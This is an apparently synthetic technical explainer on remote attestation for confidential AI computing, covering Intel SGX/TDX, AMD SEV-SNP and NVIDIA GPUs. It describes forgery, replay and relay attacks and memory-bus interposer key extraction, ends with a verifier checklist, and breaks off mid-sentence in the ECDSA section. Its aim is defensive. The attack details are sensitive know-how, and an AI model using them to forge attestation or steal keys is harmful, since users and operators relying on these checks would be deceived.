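# Attestation of hardware and software for AI systems: forgery, replay, relay and trust in distributed networks

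## What remote attestation proves and who relies on it

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what hardware it is and what software it runs. A chip inside the machine signs a short statement, called the report, and the distant party checks it before handing over anything valuable. Intel's term for the report is "quote", and the term in internet standards is "evidence".

An iPhone example shows why someone would want remote attestation. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some private messages, but the model on the phone is too small for the job, so the phone sends the text to a server. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the server has to decrypt it to run the model. The user then normally has only the operator's promise that nobody logs or reads it. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the service it introduced in 2024, acknowledges that outsiders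 generally can't check such promises.

Apple publishes a measurement of every production release of its server software in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the software and settings a machine loaded. Changing a single line produces a completely different hash. The phone encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. If an engineer added a line that saved users' messages, the measurement would change, and the phone would not give that server the means to read the request. In June 2026, with *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple extended the scheme to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip.

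Attestation has uses beyond private AI services like this one. A company can withhold a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, until the machine that will run them passes attestation. In federated learning, where many parties train one model without pooling their data, reports can show that each party ran the agreed code. Some open compute networks admit strangers' machines based largely on a valid report. Auditors hope to use reports to establish which model a company tested or served.

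### The parties and their vocabulary

Most of the field's terms come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes internet standards. It defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that makes the report. The verifier checks the report, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by sending data or releasing a key. One machine can hold several roles. In Apple's service, the server is the attester, and the phone is both the verifier and the relying party.

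The verifier is often a separate service, used in one of two common ways. The relying party can forward the attester's report to the verifier and wait for an answer. Or the attester can send its report to the verifier first, get a signed result, and show that result to relying parties like a passport. The passport arrangement is simpler for relying parties because they need to understand only the verifier's result, not the chip makers' formats. In both arrangements, the relying party has to trust the verifier to check reports properly.

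Besides the report, the verifier needs reference values, which are the measurements it expects from approved software, and an endorsement, which gives it a reason to trust the signature. An endorsement is a signed statement in which someone, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device. It is typically a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the chip.

A chain of measurements has to start with a component that nothing else measures. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that boots in three stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel before starting that. A tampered kernel can't hide its own tampering, because the measurement happens before it runs. The read-only code is a root of trust, which means everybody has to assume it behaves correctly because nothing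 below it can check it. Attestation still requires trust, but only in a small set of components and, in practice, the company that made them.

Sardar, Fossati and Frost object in *SoK* that this vocabulary leaves out local attestation, in which one protected program checks another on the same processor, and that it can't express Intel's older scheme for anonymous reports. Both complaints seem fair, though neither gap matters much for attacks on a distant party.

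### The basic exchange

The verifier starts by choosing a random number *n*, called a nonce, which it uses once and never again. It sends *n* to the attester. The attester returns three things, *m*, *d* and the signature

Sign_sk(*m*, *d*, *n*)

Here *m* is the measurement and *d* is data that the attester chooses. The subscript *sk* stands for the attestation key, a private key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The verifier uses the matching public key to test whether the signature fits *m*, *d* and *n*. The test fails if anyone alters any of the three after signing.

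Software on the attester usually generates a fresh pair of encryption keys and puts a hash of the public key in the field *d*. The report then authenticates that key too, so the relying party knows which key to encrypt to.

A toy version, with values far shorter than real ones, goes like this. A phone picks *n* = 4182 and sends it to a server. The server has loaded the approved program, whose measurement is 7F3A. The program generates a key pair, and the hash of its public key is C9D0. The chip signs (7F3A, C9D0, 4182), and the server sends back the first two values, the signature and the public key itself. Now the phone goes through its checks:

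- The manufacturer's certificate covers the key that made the signature, and the signature fits the three values.
- 7F3A is on the phone's list of approved measurements.
- 4182 is the number the phone sent a moment ago.
- The public key on offer really does hash to C9D0.

The phone encrypts the user's text with that public key. Only the approved program holds the matching private key, so no other program can decrypt the text.

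If the server's operator adds a line of code that saves every message, the measurement becomes 02B1. The chip signs that value, and the phone stops because 02B1 is not on its list. The operator could change 02B1 back to 7F3A in the reply, but then the signature would not match, and making a new one requires *sk*. The scheme therefore assumes that *sk* stays in the chip and that the chip signs the measurement of what the machine actually loaded.

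Real products arrange the same elements differently. *Attestation Capabilities of Trusted Execution Environments in the Wild*, by Christer and Rezabek, describes how this works in Intel SGX. The protected program writes its answer to the challenge and a fresh public key into one small document, and the report carries a hash of that document. The nonce and the key therefore share one field, and the verifier has to recompute the hash to check either of them.

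Sardar (2026) warns in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* that a nonce chosen by the attester gives no protection against old reports. The attester can prepare a report while its software is clean and send it after the software has been compromised.

### Four conclusions, and how each can fail

It's tempting to treat a valid report as one fact, "this server is fine". It is really four, and the verifier has to establish each of them separately:

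1. The signing key belongs to genuine hardware. The manufacturer's endorsement supports this.
2. The measurement is true and approved. The comparison with reference values settles whether it is approved. Whether it is true depends on the hardware and firmware that recorded it.
3. The report is current. The nonce supports this.
4. The report describes the machine at the other end of this connection. Only *d* can support this, and only if the verifier compares it with the key that the connection really uses.

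Forgery means producing a report that passes verification but contains a false claim. It targets the first or the second conclusion. The most direct method is to steal *sk*. Anyone who copies the key from one chip can sign any measurement on any laptop, and the manufacturer's certificate will still match. Researchers have done this in the laboratory. Intel (2025) acknowledges that two research teams, each using an interposer (a device placed between processor and memory), found methods that can reach SGX attestation keys.

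The other way is to corrupt the data that the key signs, without touching the key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from about $159 worth of parts and used it against TDX, Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. They started their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor they liked, and overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate workload. Intel's genuine module then produced a valid report containing the false value. In the toy example, the server runs software with measurement 02B1, but the chip signs 7F3A. The certificate is valid, the nonce is fresh and the encryption key matches, so the phone cannot tell that the measurement is false.

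In a replay, the attacker presents an old report that was genuine when the machine made it. Suppose the server ran the approved program on Monday, and its operator kept that day's report and installed the message-saving version on Tuesday. The old report is signed with a genuine key, and its measurement was correct on Monday. It fails only the third test, because it contains Monday's nonce. If the phone never sent a nonce, or doesn't compare it, the phone will accept the old report.

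Birkholz and colleagues note that a correct nonce shows when the attester signed the values, but the values might date from much earlier, such as the last boot. If someone breaks into a machine after it boots, the machine can still sign a fresh, accurate report of its clean start.

A relay attack targets the fourth conclusion. The dishonest server receives the phone's nonce, passes it to an honest machine elsewhere, and returns that machine's report as its own. Every value in the report is genuine, approved and fresh, but the report describes the wrong computer. Sardar likewise distinguishes replay, which involves one attester at two times, from relay, which involves two different attesters.

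In the toy example, *d* protects the phone. The relayed report contains the hash of the honest machine's public key, so the phone either notices a mismatch or encrypts to a key the dishonest server can't use. Real connections are harder to secure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds a report to the protocol that secures web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped a relay in which the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected systems include the one Meta built for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

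None of these defences can replace another. A thief who has stolen the key can sign a fresh nonce, and relay works even if the key is perfectly protected, because the attacker never needs to obtain it. When a vendor says its service "supports attestation", it's worth asking which of the four conclusions its client software checks.

### Two kinds of hardware: TPM and TEE

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security chip separate from the main processor. It stores measurements, protects keys and signs reports. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself and needs another component to supply them. The attesting system therefore consists of the TPM and that component, which is usually the firmware and the early stages of the boot process. If that component supplies false values, the TPM will still sign them.

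A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's own operator. Christer and Rezabek distinguish two designs. In the older one, which Intel SGX uses, a developer splits an application and puts only the sensitive part into a protected region called an enclave. The newer design protects an entire virtual machine, and this is the approach of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. It suits AI work better, because a whole software stack can move in without anyone cutting it in two. The processor encrypts the memory of such a confidential virtual machine and keeps the hypervisor out. (The hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer.)

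A TPM reports how a machine started, but the administrator can still read whatever is in memory. A TEE prevents this for one part of the machine and reports on that part. It also makes the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must be correct for the protection to hold, much smaller, because it no longer has to include the host's operating system or hypervisor.

For its expansion to Google's data centres, Apple chose not to rely on the TEE alone. It counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base, although a TEE is meant to make that unnecessary, and subjects them to the same public inspection as the rest. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors.

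### The threat model

Most internet protocols assume two trustworthy computers with an attacker on the network between them. Attestation assumes that the remote computer itself may be hostile. Sardar notes that the attacker may have administrator rights or physical control of the device.

The standard threat model for TEEs assumes that the attacker controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. In a cloud, the provider controls all three. Papers that build on attestation tend to add a convenient assumption. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new kind of verifier, lets the cloud provider control all the host software and the network but assumes that nobody can make the hardware sign false measurements. This is reasonable in a paper about verifiers, but it excludes forgery from the threat model, and anyone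 who deploys such a system depends on that assumption whether or not they have read it.

AMD and Intel promise little or no protection against physical attacks. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used an interposer on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier position that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering with memory or restoring its old contents.

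Schneier (2025) objects to this defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Confidential computing is sold on the promise that customers need not trust the cloud provider, which has physical access to the servers. The chip makers can fairly answer that their technical papers stated the limits on physical protection years ago. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their attack needs only brief physical access, once, to install the device, after which everything runs in software. They list rogue technicians, tampering during shipping and legal compulsion as ways to get that access.

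How much the exclusion of physical attacks matters depends on who has the machine. Such an attack is risky at a large provider, which has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. A stranger who joins an open compute network with a server in the garage can spend days attacking it. Intel advises relying parties to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. Birkholz and colleagues had already observed that a verifier might accept a device on its owner's premises and refuse the same model in somebody else's hands. A manufacturer's endorsement covers both devices equally, so the verifier can't use it to tell them apart.

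Apple is unusual in including sophisticated attackers with physical access in its threat model. It builds its own servers, takes high-resolution images of their components, seals each machine with a tamper switch and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the machines arrive at the data centre. A server gets a certificate only after these steps, and phones won't send anything to a server without one. Apple also hides users' identities from the systems that route requests, so that an attacker who captures one server can't steer a chosen person's messages to it. These measures depend on controlling the supply chain from the factory onwards, which few operators do.

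Physical security isn't enough, because some attacks use only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one against AMD SEV-SNP, which AMD designed to withstand a malicious hypervisor. In this attack, the hypervisor interferes with the chip's setup of its memory protections, so that the setup appears to succeed while critical protections remain off. The attacker can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines, or forge valid attestation reports.

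## How processors and GPUs produce and sign a report

The toy exchange used one signing key inside the chip and one certificate for it, but real products use several keys. *SoK: Understanding Design Choices and Pitfalls of Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the common pattern. The manufacturer keeps a root key and uses it to endorse an attestation key in each chip. A trusted component on the machine then signs reports with that attestation key. Intel uses software for this component, AMD uses a small separate processor, and NVIDIA uses a microcontroller on the GPU.

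### Intel SGX and TDX

An SGX enclave gets its measurement while it loads. As Christer and Rezabek explain, a register called MRENCLAVE records the contents and positions of the enclave's memory pages. Another register, MRSIGNER, holds a hash of the developer's public key, so a verifier can choose to accept any program from that developer instead of one exact build.

The TDX module, Intel-signed software that sits between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machines, measures the pages that a virtual machine starts with and records the result as MRTD. But the machine keeps loading software after launch. According to Li and colleagues, designs of this kind usually measure only a secure BIOS at launch and rely on it to check the operating system and applications. TDX has separate registers, the RTMRs, for measurements of this later software. A verifier who checks only MRTD may learn very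 little about what the machine ended up running.

The processor first uses a secret key when the software requests a report. It puts the measurements and the software's chosen data *d* into a local report and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute or check. The processor never releases this key to ordinary software. A distant phone can't check the tag because it doesn't have the key, and giving it the key would also let it forge tags.

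The Quoting Enclave turns the local report into one that outsiders can check. Intel writes and signs this enclave, which runs on the same processor as the software being attested. The enclave checks the report's tag and, if it is correct, replaces it with a signature from the attestation key, whose private half only the enclave holds. TDX has its own Quoting Enclave, which also runs in SGX, so TDX reports pass through SGX too.

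According to Intel's (2025) specification of the library that makes and checks SGX quotes, the Quoting Enclave derives its attestation key from a "seal key" that it gets from the processor. The seal key is a secret that depends on the chip, the enclave's author and the current version numbers. The enclave runs it through an AES-based function three times, joins the outputs and turns the first 320 bits into a key pair. The same inputs always produce the same pair, so the enclave never has to store it. Updating the firmware or the enclave produces a new pair.

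Li and colleagues point out that software can sign reports with more advanced schemes than fixed hardware can, but that a privileged enclave is an obvious target for attackers.

A verifier has no reason yet to trust the attestation key, because the Quoting Enclave generated it itself. The Quoting Enclave therefore puts a hash of the public key into a local report about itself and passes the report to another Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which signs it with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The PCK is specific to the processor and its current firmware versions.

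Sharemind's documentation page *Intel SGX Remote Attestation* traces the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) back to a root provisioning key that differs in every processor. On the machine, only the Provisioning Certification Enclave can derive the PCK from this root key. To support attestation, Intel also keeps a copy of each processor's root key, which it uses to work out and certify the public key that matches the PCK. With these copies, Intel could in principle sign reports on behalf of any of its processors, so customers have to trust the company not to misuse or lose them.

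Intel's root key certifies an intermediate key, which in turn signs a certificate for each PCK. Intel alone holds both of these private keys. The verifier ends up with three linked signatures:

- Sign_Intel(public PCK, version numbers)
- Sign_PCK(report on the Quoting Enclave, hash of the public attestation key)
- Sign_AK(report on the application)

Here *AK* is the attestation key. The verifier works from the top down, using each signature to justify trust in the key that made the next one. Someone who has copied a PCK can use it to certify an attestation key they made on a laptop, so they don't need a Quoting Enclave.

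### What Intel's status labels mean

All three signatures can be valid on a machine with a known security hole. The PCK certificate therefore lists the version numbers of the firmware that matters for security. Intel publishes signed data for each processor family that assign a status to those numbers, and the verifier looks the machine up. The main labels are these:

| Status | Condition of the machine | What to do about it |
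|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | It has the latest security patches and needs no further changes | Nothing |
| SWHardeningNeeded | It has the latest patches, but some flaws need countermeasures in the enclave's own code | Find out whether the developer added them |
| ConfigurationNeeded | It has the latest patches, but its hardware settings may expose the enclave | Change the settings |
| OutOfDate | It lacks firmware or software patches | Install them |
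| Revoked | Intel has withdrawn its trust | Reject the machine |

Combined labels cover machines with more than one problem. Intel tells verifiers to make no exceptions for a revoked key or an invalid signature. Verifiers can use their judgement on the other results, and might, for instance, give a data centre extra time to install patches. The library also returns a date for the machine's patch level, and the machine has the fixes for all security advisories dated on or before it.

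The library is easy to misuse. Its main function returns "success" whenever it manages to evaluate the report, and puts the status in a separate output, so a client that checks only the return value will accept a machine that is OutOfDate. Expired certificates or status data don't cause an error either, but are flagged in another output. Intel's strict policy requires the return value and both outputs to be right.

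The UpToDate status describes only patches and settings, so a server with an interposer on its memory can still be UpToDate.

### AMD SEV-SNP and its versioned key

The AMD Secure Processor, a small ARM core that runs its own firmware separately from the main cores, signs AMD's reports. Christer and Rezabek describe the sequence. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the secure processor measures its initial memory and creates keys for private messages between itself and the virtual machine. The virtual machine can then request a report at any time through the hypervisor, which can't read the request, or alter it without being detected. The secure processor returns a signed report containing the launch measurement, the firmware versions, the chip ID and the virtual machine's data *d*.

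The signing key is the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), or an alternative for cloud providers called the VLEK. AMD introduced the VCEK to fix a weakness in older versions of SEV. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the weakness. Those versions used one key for the whole life of the chip and recorded the firmware version only as a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware with a known bug, use the bug to steal the key, and then sign reports claiming any firmware version. Updating the firmware didn't prevent this because the key stayed the same.

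The VCEK changes with the firmware version. Each chip contains a secret root seed *s*. Read-only code, the first to run at startup, applies a hash function H to this seed over and over. For firmware version *v*, a number from 0 to 255, the result is

T_v = H^(255 − v)(*s*)

where the exponent is the number of times in a row that the code applies H. A lower version number means more rounds of hashing. For versions 3 and 5:

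T_5 = H^250(*s*)

T_3 = H^252(*s*) = H(H(T_5))

Anyone with T_5 can get T_3 by hashing it twice. Getting T_5 from T_3 would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible if the function is a good cryptographic one. So an attacker who breaks into version 3 can get its key but can't use it to derive the version 5 key. A verifier who insists on version 5 or later can ignore the break-in.

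In the real scheme, version 5 firmware receives H(00000000, T_5) instead of T_5 itself, and later keys are derived from that hash. The firmware also receives T_4, from which it can compute the values for version 4 and below. The zeros keep the values passed between boot stages separate from the version chain. The read-only code then locks *s* and erases the values for versions above 5. On EPYC Milan processors, Shen and Qin found the same procedure repeated at each stage. The read-only code derives a seed for the bootloader, the bootloader derives one for the SEV firmware, and another step covers the processor's microcode. The final key therefore depends on the version of every stage.

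AMD deliberately lets new firmware compute the signing keys of older versions. An operator can install an update and keep signing reports as the old version for a while, so that customers' existing certificates still work. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a command that ends this period: it commits the installed firmware, blocks a return to the earlier version and raises the reported version to match.

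This scheme depends on keeping *s* secret. Since *s* is T_255, anyone who learns it can compute the keys for every version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet. A firmware update can't replace *s*. Shen and Qin extracted *s* from Milan processors using only software.

According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the rest of the chain starts with an AMD root key for each product line, which certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEKs. To get a VCEK's certificate, the verifier sends AMD's web service the chip ID and the firmware version numbers from the report. The request includes four version numbers for Milan processors and five for the newer Turin generation.

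AMD generates each certificate on request and doesn't store it, so the company must be able to work out the public key of any chip at any version. This suggests that AMD keeps a copy of every root seed or something equivalent, much as Intel keeps the root provisioning keys.

Customers can fetch certificates for unreleased firmware to make upgrades smoother. However, according to the document's list of errors, the service rejects version numbers above the latest.

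AMD's service supplies certificates and a revocation list for each product, but no status labels like Intel's, so verifiers have to decide for themselves which versions are recent enough. There seems to be no way to single out one compromised chip on the revocation list, because standard lists identify certificates by serial number and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. A verifier who wants to block one chip should keep a separate list of chip IDs.

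### NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode

Most AI work runs on GPUs, so an attested CPU offers little protection if it passes decrypted data to a GPU that the operator controls. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but hasn't published a full specification. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the design from patents, talks, the open-source part of the driver and its own experiments.

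NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, each stage of its firmware checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before running it. This keeps out unsigned firmware, but signed firmware can be old or flawed, and someone who controls the host can change the GPU's security settings. The GPU therefore measures its firmware and settings. During startup, it derives an attestation key and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for it. The private halves of both keys stay on the GPU.

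It isn't entirely clear which part of the GPU signs the report. According to NVIDIA's patents, it is a microcontroller called SEC2, but according to a company presentation, it is a different one. Gu and colleagues argue that the discrepancy doesn't matter to users because both microcontrollers are within the trusted part of the GPU.

The verifier can run inside the CPU's confidential virtual machine. It picks a nonce and requests a report through the driver, then collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier replaces that certificate with its own copy. It checks each signature and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

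The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The verifier then checks the report's signature, reads the driver and firmware versions, and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions. The GPU fails if any record doesn't match its reference value. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU won't run any programs until it is in that state.

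Customers who don't want to do this themselves can use the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which NVIDIA runs in an attested enclave in the cloud. The service checks the GPU's evidence and issues a signed token, which other software can accept like the passport described earlier. NVIDIA then makes the GPU, writes the reference values and verifies the evidence. Customers who run the verifier locally still rely on NVIDIA for the first two. NVIDIA says the service collects IP addresses and information that uniquely identifies each GPU.

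To protect a workload, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, under Intel TDX or AMD SEV. The driver in that virtual machine and the GPU's firmware communicate under SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices and securing connections to them. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret over a connection that others can read. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for commands, data transfers and error messages. Only encrypted data passes between the CPU and GPU, through a "bounce buffer", a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can see.

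The GPU decrypts the data it receives and keeps them unencrypted in its own memory, behind access controls. NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe this memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers as a goal, both on the GPU connection and on DDR memory. But the DDR memory belongs to the CPU, so that part of the goal depends on Intel's and AMD's limited promises about physical attacks.

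### What ties the GPU report to the CPU report

Intel describes the CPU and GPU as independent TEEs, so customers have to gather evidence from two services. The CPU's report doesn't name a GPU, and the GPU's report doesn't contain the measurement of a virtual machine. The two reports are signed with different companies' keys. If a customer receives a valid report of each kind, both with the right nonce, the nonce shows that both are fresh. However, the host might have obtained the GPU report from a GPU in another building.

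The software in the confidential virtual machine connects the CPU's report to the GPU. The report shows which software started in the virtual machine. If this includes an approved driver and verifier, the customer can infer that they checked the GPU properly and would have refused to use it if it had failed. The session keys then tie that virtual machine to the GPU that took part in the key exchange. If the host reassigns the GPU to another virtual machine, the GPU's reset destroys the keys and ends the old session.

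This reasoning depends on the CPU's measurements covering the driver and the verifier. The GPU can report the driver's version, but the driver runs on the CPU, so the GPU can't detect whether somebody has modified it. The reasoning also depends on the CPU's report being true. An operator who can forge that report can claim that an approved verifier checked the GPU when none did.

Developers can make the link more explicit by putting a hash of the GPU's report into the CPU report's field *d*, next to the hash of the encryption key. This shows that the software in the virtual machine had that GPU report, but a verifier still has to rely on the software to get the report from the attached GPU.

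Intel's Trust Authority, a verification service for TDX, can work alongside NVIDIA's service, with each company checking its own hardware. This is easier for customers, but they still need to trust the software that collected the evidence.

### How newer GPU generations differ

Large models often need several GPUs, but early releases for the H100 supported only one per confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode for Hopper that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine, though traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts that traffic.

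With a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, a Blackwell GPU can also bypass the bounce buffer and access the virtual machine's protected memory directly over an encrypted connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this option as available in one place and as a future one in another. They also write that NVIDIA's software automatically replaces encryption keys before overuse makes them insecure, but according to NVIDIA's release notes for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, its single-GPU mode doesn't yet support this key rotation. Customers should therefore check what their own system supports.

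Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends attestation from single servers to whole racks. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin as a supported platform. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA says confidential computing covers the whole rack. A verifier then has to assess dozens of processors and the switches between them. NVIDIA's summary of a talk at CC Summit (2026) in June called attesting them "as a unified trusted system" a challenge.

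Using NVIDIA's CPUs could make it easier to connect the CPU and GPU reports, since one company designs both chips, but it also concentrates trust in that company. Under Apple's rule that sensitive components need roots of trust from two independent vendors, such a rack would need at least one from outside NVIDIA.

Customers should also check what "confidential" means in a particular deployment. NVIDIA's current documentation describes three arrangements, two of which isolate a virtual machine or container from the host's privileged software. The third, meant for AI labs with dedicated machines, protects the customer from the owner of the building, but the customer controls the host and must still trust its software and administrators.

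### A verifier's checklist

The verifier should first send a fresh nonce. It should then check the report's certificates and signatures before its values, because the values can't be trusted until the signature over them has been verified. It should release data or keys only after every check has passed.

1. Follow the certificates from a trusted copy of the manufacturer's root certificate down to the key that signed the report. This rules out keys that the manufacturer never endorsed, but not genuine keys that somebody has stolen.
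2. Check for revoked certificates, using current data and a reliable clock. This rules out keys that the manufacturer has withdrawn.
3. Verify the signature on the report. On Intel systems, also check the identity of the Quoting Enclave and the hash of its attestation key. This rules out changes made after signing and reports from an impostor enclave.
4. Compare the firmware versions or status label with a minimum standard. This rules out machines that lack fixes for known flaws.
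5. Compare the measurements and settings with the reference values, including the runtime registers where the system has them. This rules out unapproved software and unsafe settings, provided that the hardware measured them honestly.
6. Compare the nonce with the one sent. This rules out old reports.
7. Compare *d* with the key that the connection actually uses. This rules out a report from another machine, provided that only the attested software can use that key.
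8. Repeat the first six checks for the GPU with NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. This rules out counterfeit GPUs, outdated firmware and a GPU with its confidential mode switched off.
9. Confirm that the software covered by the CPU's report includes the approved driver and GPU verifier, and that this software accepted the GPU it is using. This rules out a GPU report that the host simply fetched from elsewhere and attached to a genuine CPU report.

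## Forging reports with a stolen signing key

Copying a protected server's signing key is more useful to an attacker than breaking in and reading the data on that server, because the key works on any computer. In the toy exchange, a laptop with a copy of *sk* passes all of the phone's checks, although it has no TEE and has never run the approved program. The thief can sign a different measurement for the next customer, set up a hundred more laptops, and keep forging reports after the original server is scrapped.

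A stolen key has limits. The thief still needs customers to connect to the laptop, which a dishonest cloud provider or someone running a node in an open network can easily arrange. The key also belongs to one chip, which current Intel and AMD certificates identify, so reports from all hundred laptops name the same processor. This lets a verifier keep most thieves out, but only if it checks for approved chips instead of accepting any genuine one.

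### Earlier thefts from SGX and SEV

Researchers have been extracting attestation keys from Intel processors since 2018. Foreshadow, published that year, exploited speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before confirming that they should run. It read enclave data, including the Quoting Enclave's attestation key, from the processor's innermost cache. Intel's reports were anonymous at the time and proved only that some genuine processor had signed, so a verifier couldn't tell which chip a thief was impersonating. Intel changed its microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor, to clear this cache when an enclave stops running, and gave updated machines new keys. Reports also began to show whether hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, was active.

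SGAxe (2020) extracted the key from machines that had the earlier fixes and that Intel's attestation service still trusted. Intel updated the microcode and renewed the keys again. ÆPIC Leak (2022) obtained leftover data, some of it from enclaves, by reading certain registers of the processor's interrupt controller, without needing speculative execution. Intel changed the microcode and its SGX development kit, and recommended a mode that blocks this way of reading the registers.

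Shen and Qin cite a 2019 attack in which Buhren, Werling and Seifert took the static signing key from early AMD SEV processors. AMD responded with a versioned key, the VCEK. In 2021 Buhren and other colleagues disturbed the voltage of the AMD Secure Processor so that it accepted their own firmware, which they had labelled with the highest possible version number. This gave them secret seeds from Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, the last of which introduced SEV-SNP. Such attacks usually require opening the server, so they fall outside the standard threat model.

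Intel could fix the flaws behind Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak with updates, but the 2025 attacks exploited a design decision in memory encryption that no update can reverse.

### Deterministic memory encryption

Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt data before writing it to the memory modules. Both encrypt deterministically, which means that storing the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Intel uses a standard method called AES-XTS on blocks of 16 bytes:

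C = E_K(P ⊕ W) ⊕ W

Here *P* is the data, *C* is the ciphertext and E_K is encryption with the secret key *K*. The symbol ⊕ is XOR, a simple way of combining two strings of bits. The processor computes *W* from the block's address with another secret key. The same data therefore produces different ciphertext at different addresses, but writing it to the same address again produces the same ciphertext.

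An attacker who can watch the memory traffic can use this to build a dictionary. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at address 9000. The attacker sees A71E there when the answer must be yes, and 04C2 when it must be no. From then on, the attacker can read the answer at that address without the encryption key. This works well when a program picks from a short list of values, but it is impractical for data that could take any value, because a block has 2^128 possible contents. Intel (2026) acknowledges in its technical paper *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* that physical attackers can build such dictionaries.

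Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs didn't have this weakness. Their encryption engine kept counters that changed with every write, so writing the same data again produced different ciphertext. The engine protected these counters with further counters, in a tree whose top level was stored inside the processor, to stop an attacker from restoring an old counter.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why Intel dropped the tree for servers. Each extra level multiplies the memory that the tree can protect by eight, but it takes up storage and adds another memory access. Replacing the old design with deterministic encryption let Intel raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to TEE.fail (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). With the old design, that 2,048-fold increase would have required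 four more levels. Customers had also begun to put whole applications into enclaves, and studies had shown that heavy use of SGX memory slowed programs down. Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each memory access.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the new design doesn't stop a physical attacker from altering memory or restoring its old contents, and that it keeps data confidential only from attackers who see the ciphertext once. That confidentiality protection covers an attacker who pulls the memory modules out of a server and reads them, but not one who leaves a device on the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory.

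### WireTap and TEE.fail

Watching a server's memory traffic used to be expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the address lines of a machine with the older SGX design to learn which memory locations a program used. Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a price of about $170,000 for such a setup. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed a laboratory and costly equipment.

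WireTap, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed in September 2025, brought the price below $1,000. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that an attacker can build the interposer from second-hand electronics. It is passive, meaning it copies the traffic without changing it. The researchers used it against SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of Ritual, a company building a network on TEEs, reports that the attack takes under 45 minutes. The researchers extracted a signing key, and the SGX reports they forged with it passed verification by Intel's own library.

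TEE.fail followed in October and extended the method to DDR5 memory, TDX and AMD. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, and the attack took about 15 minutes, according to the post.

The researchers' main target was the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), with which an Intel enclave vouches for a machine's attestation keys. The enclave signs using ECDSA, a common signature method that needs a private key *x* and a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. A signature consists of a number *r*, which depends on *k*, and a number *t*:

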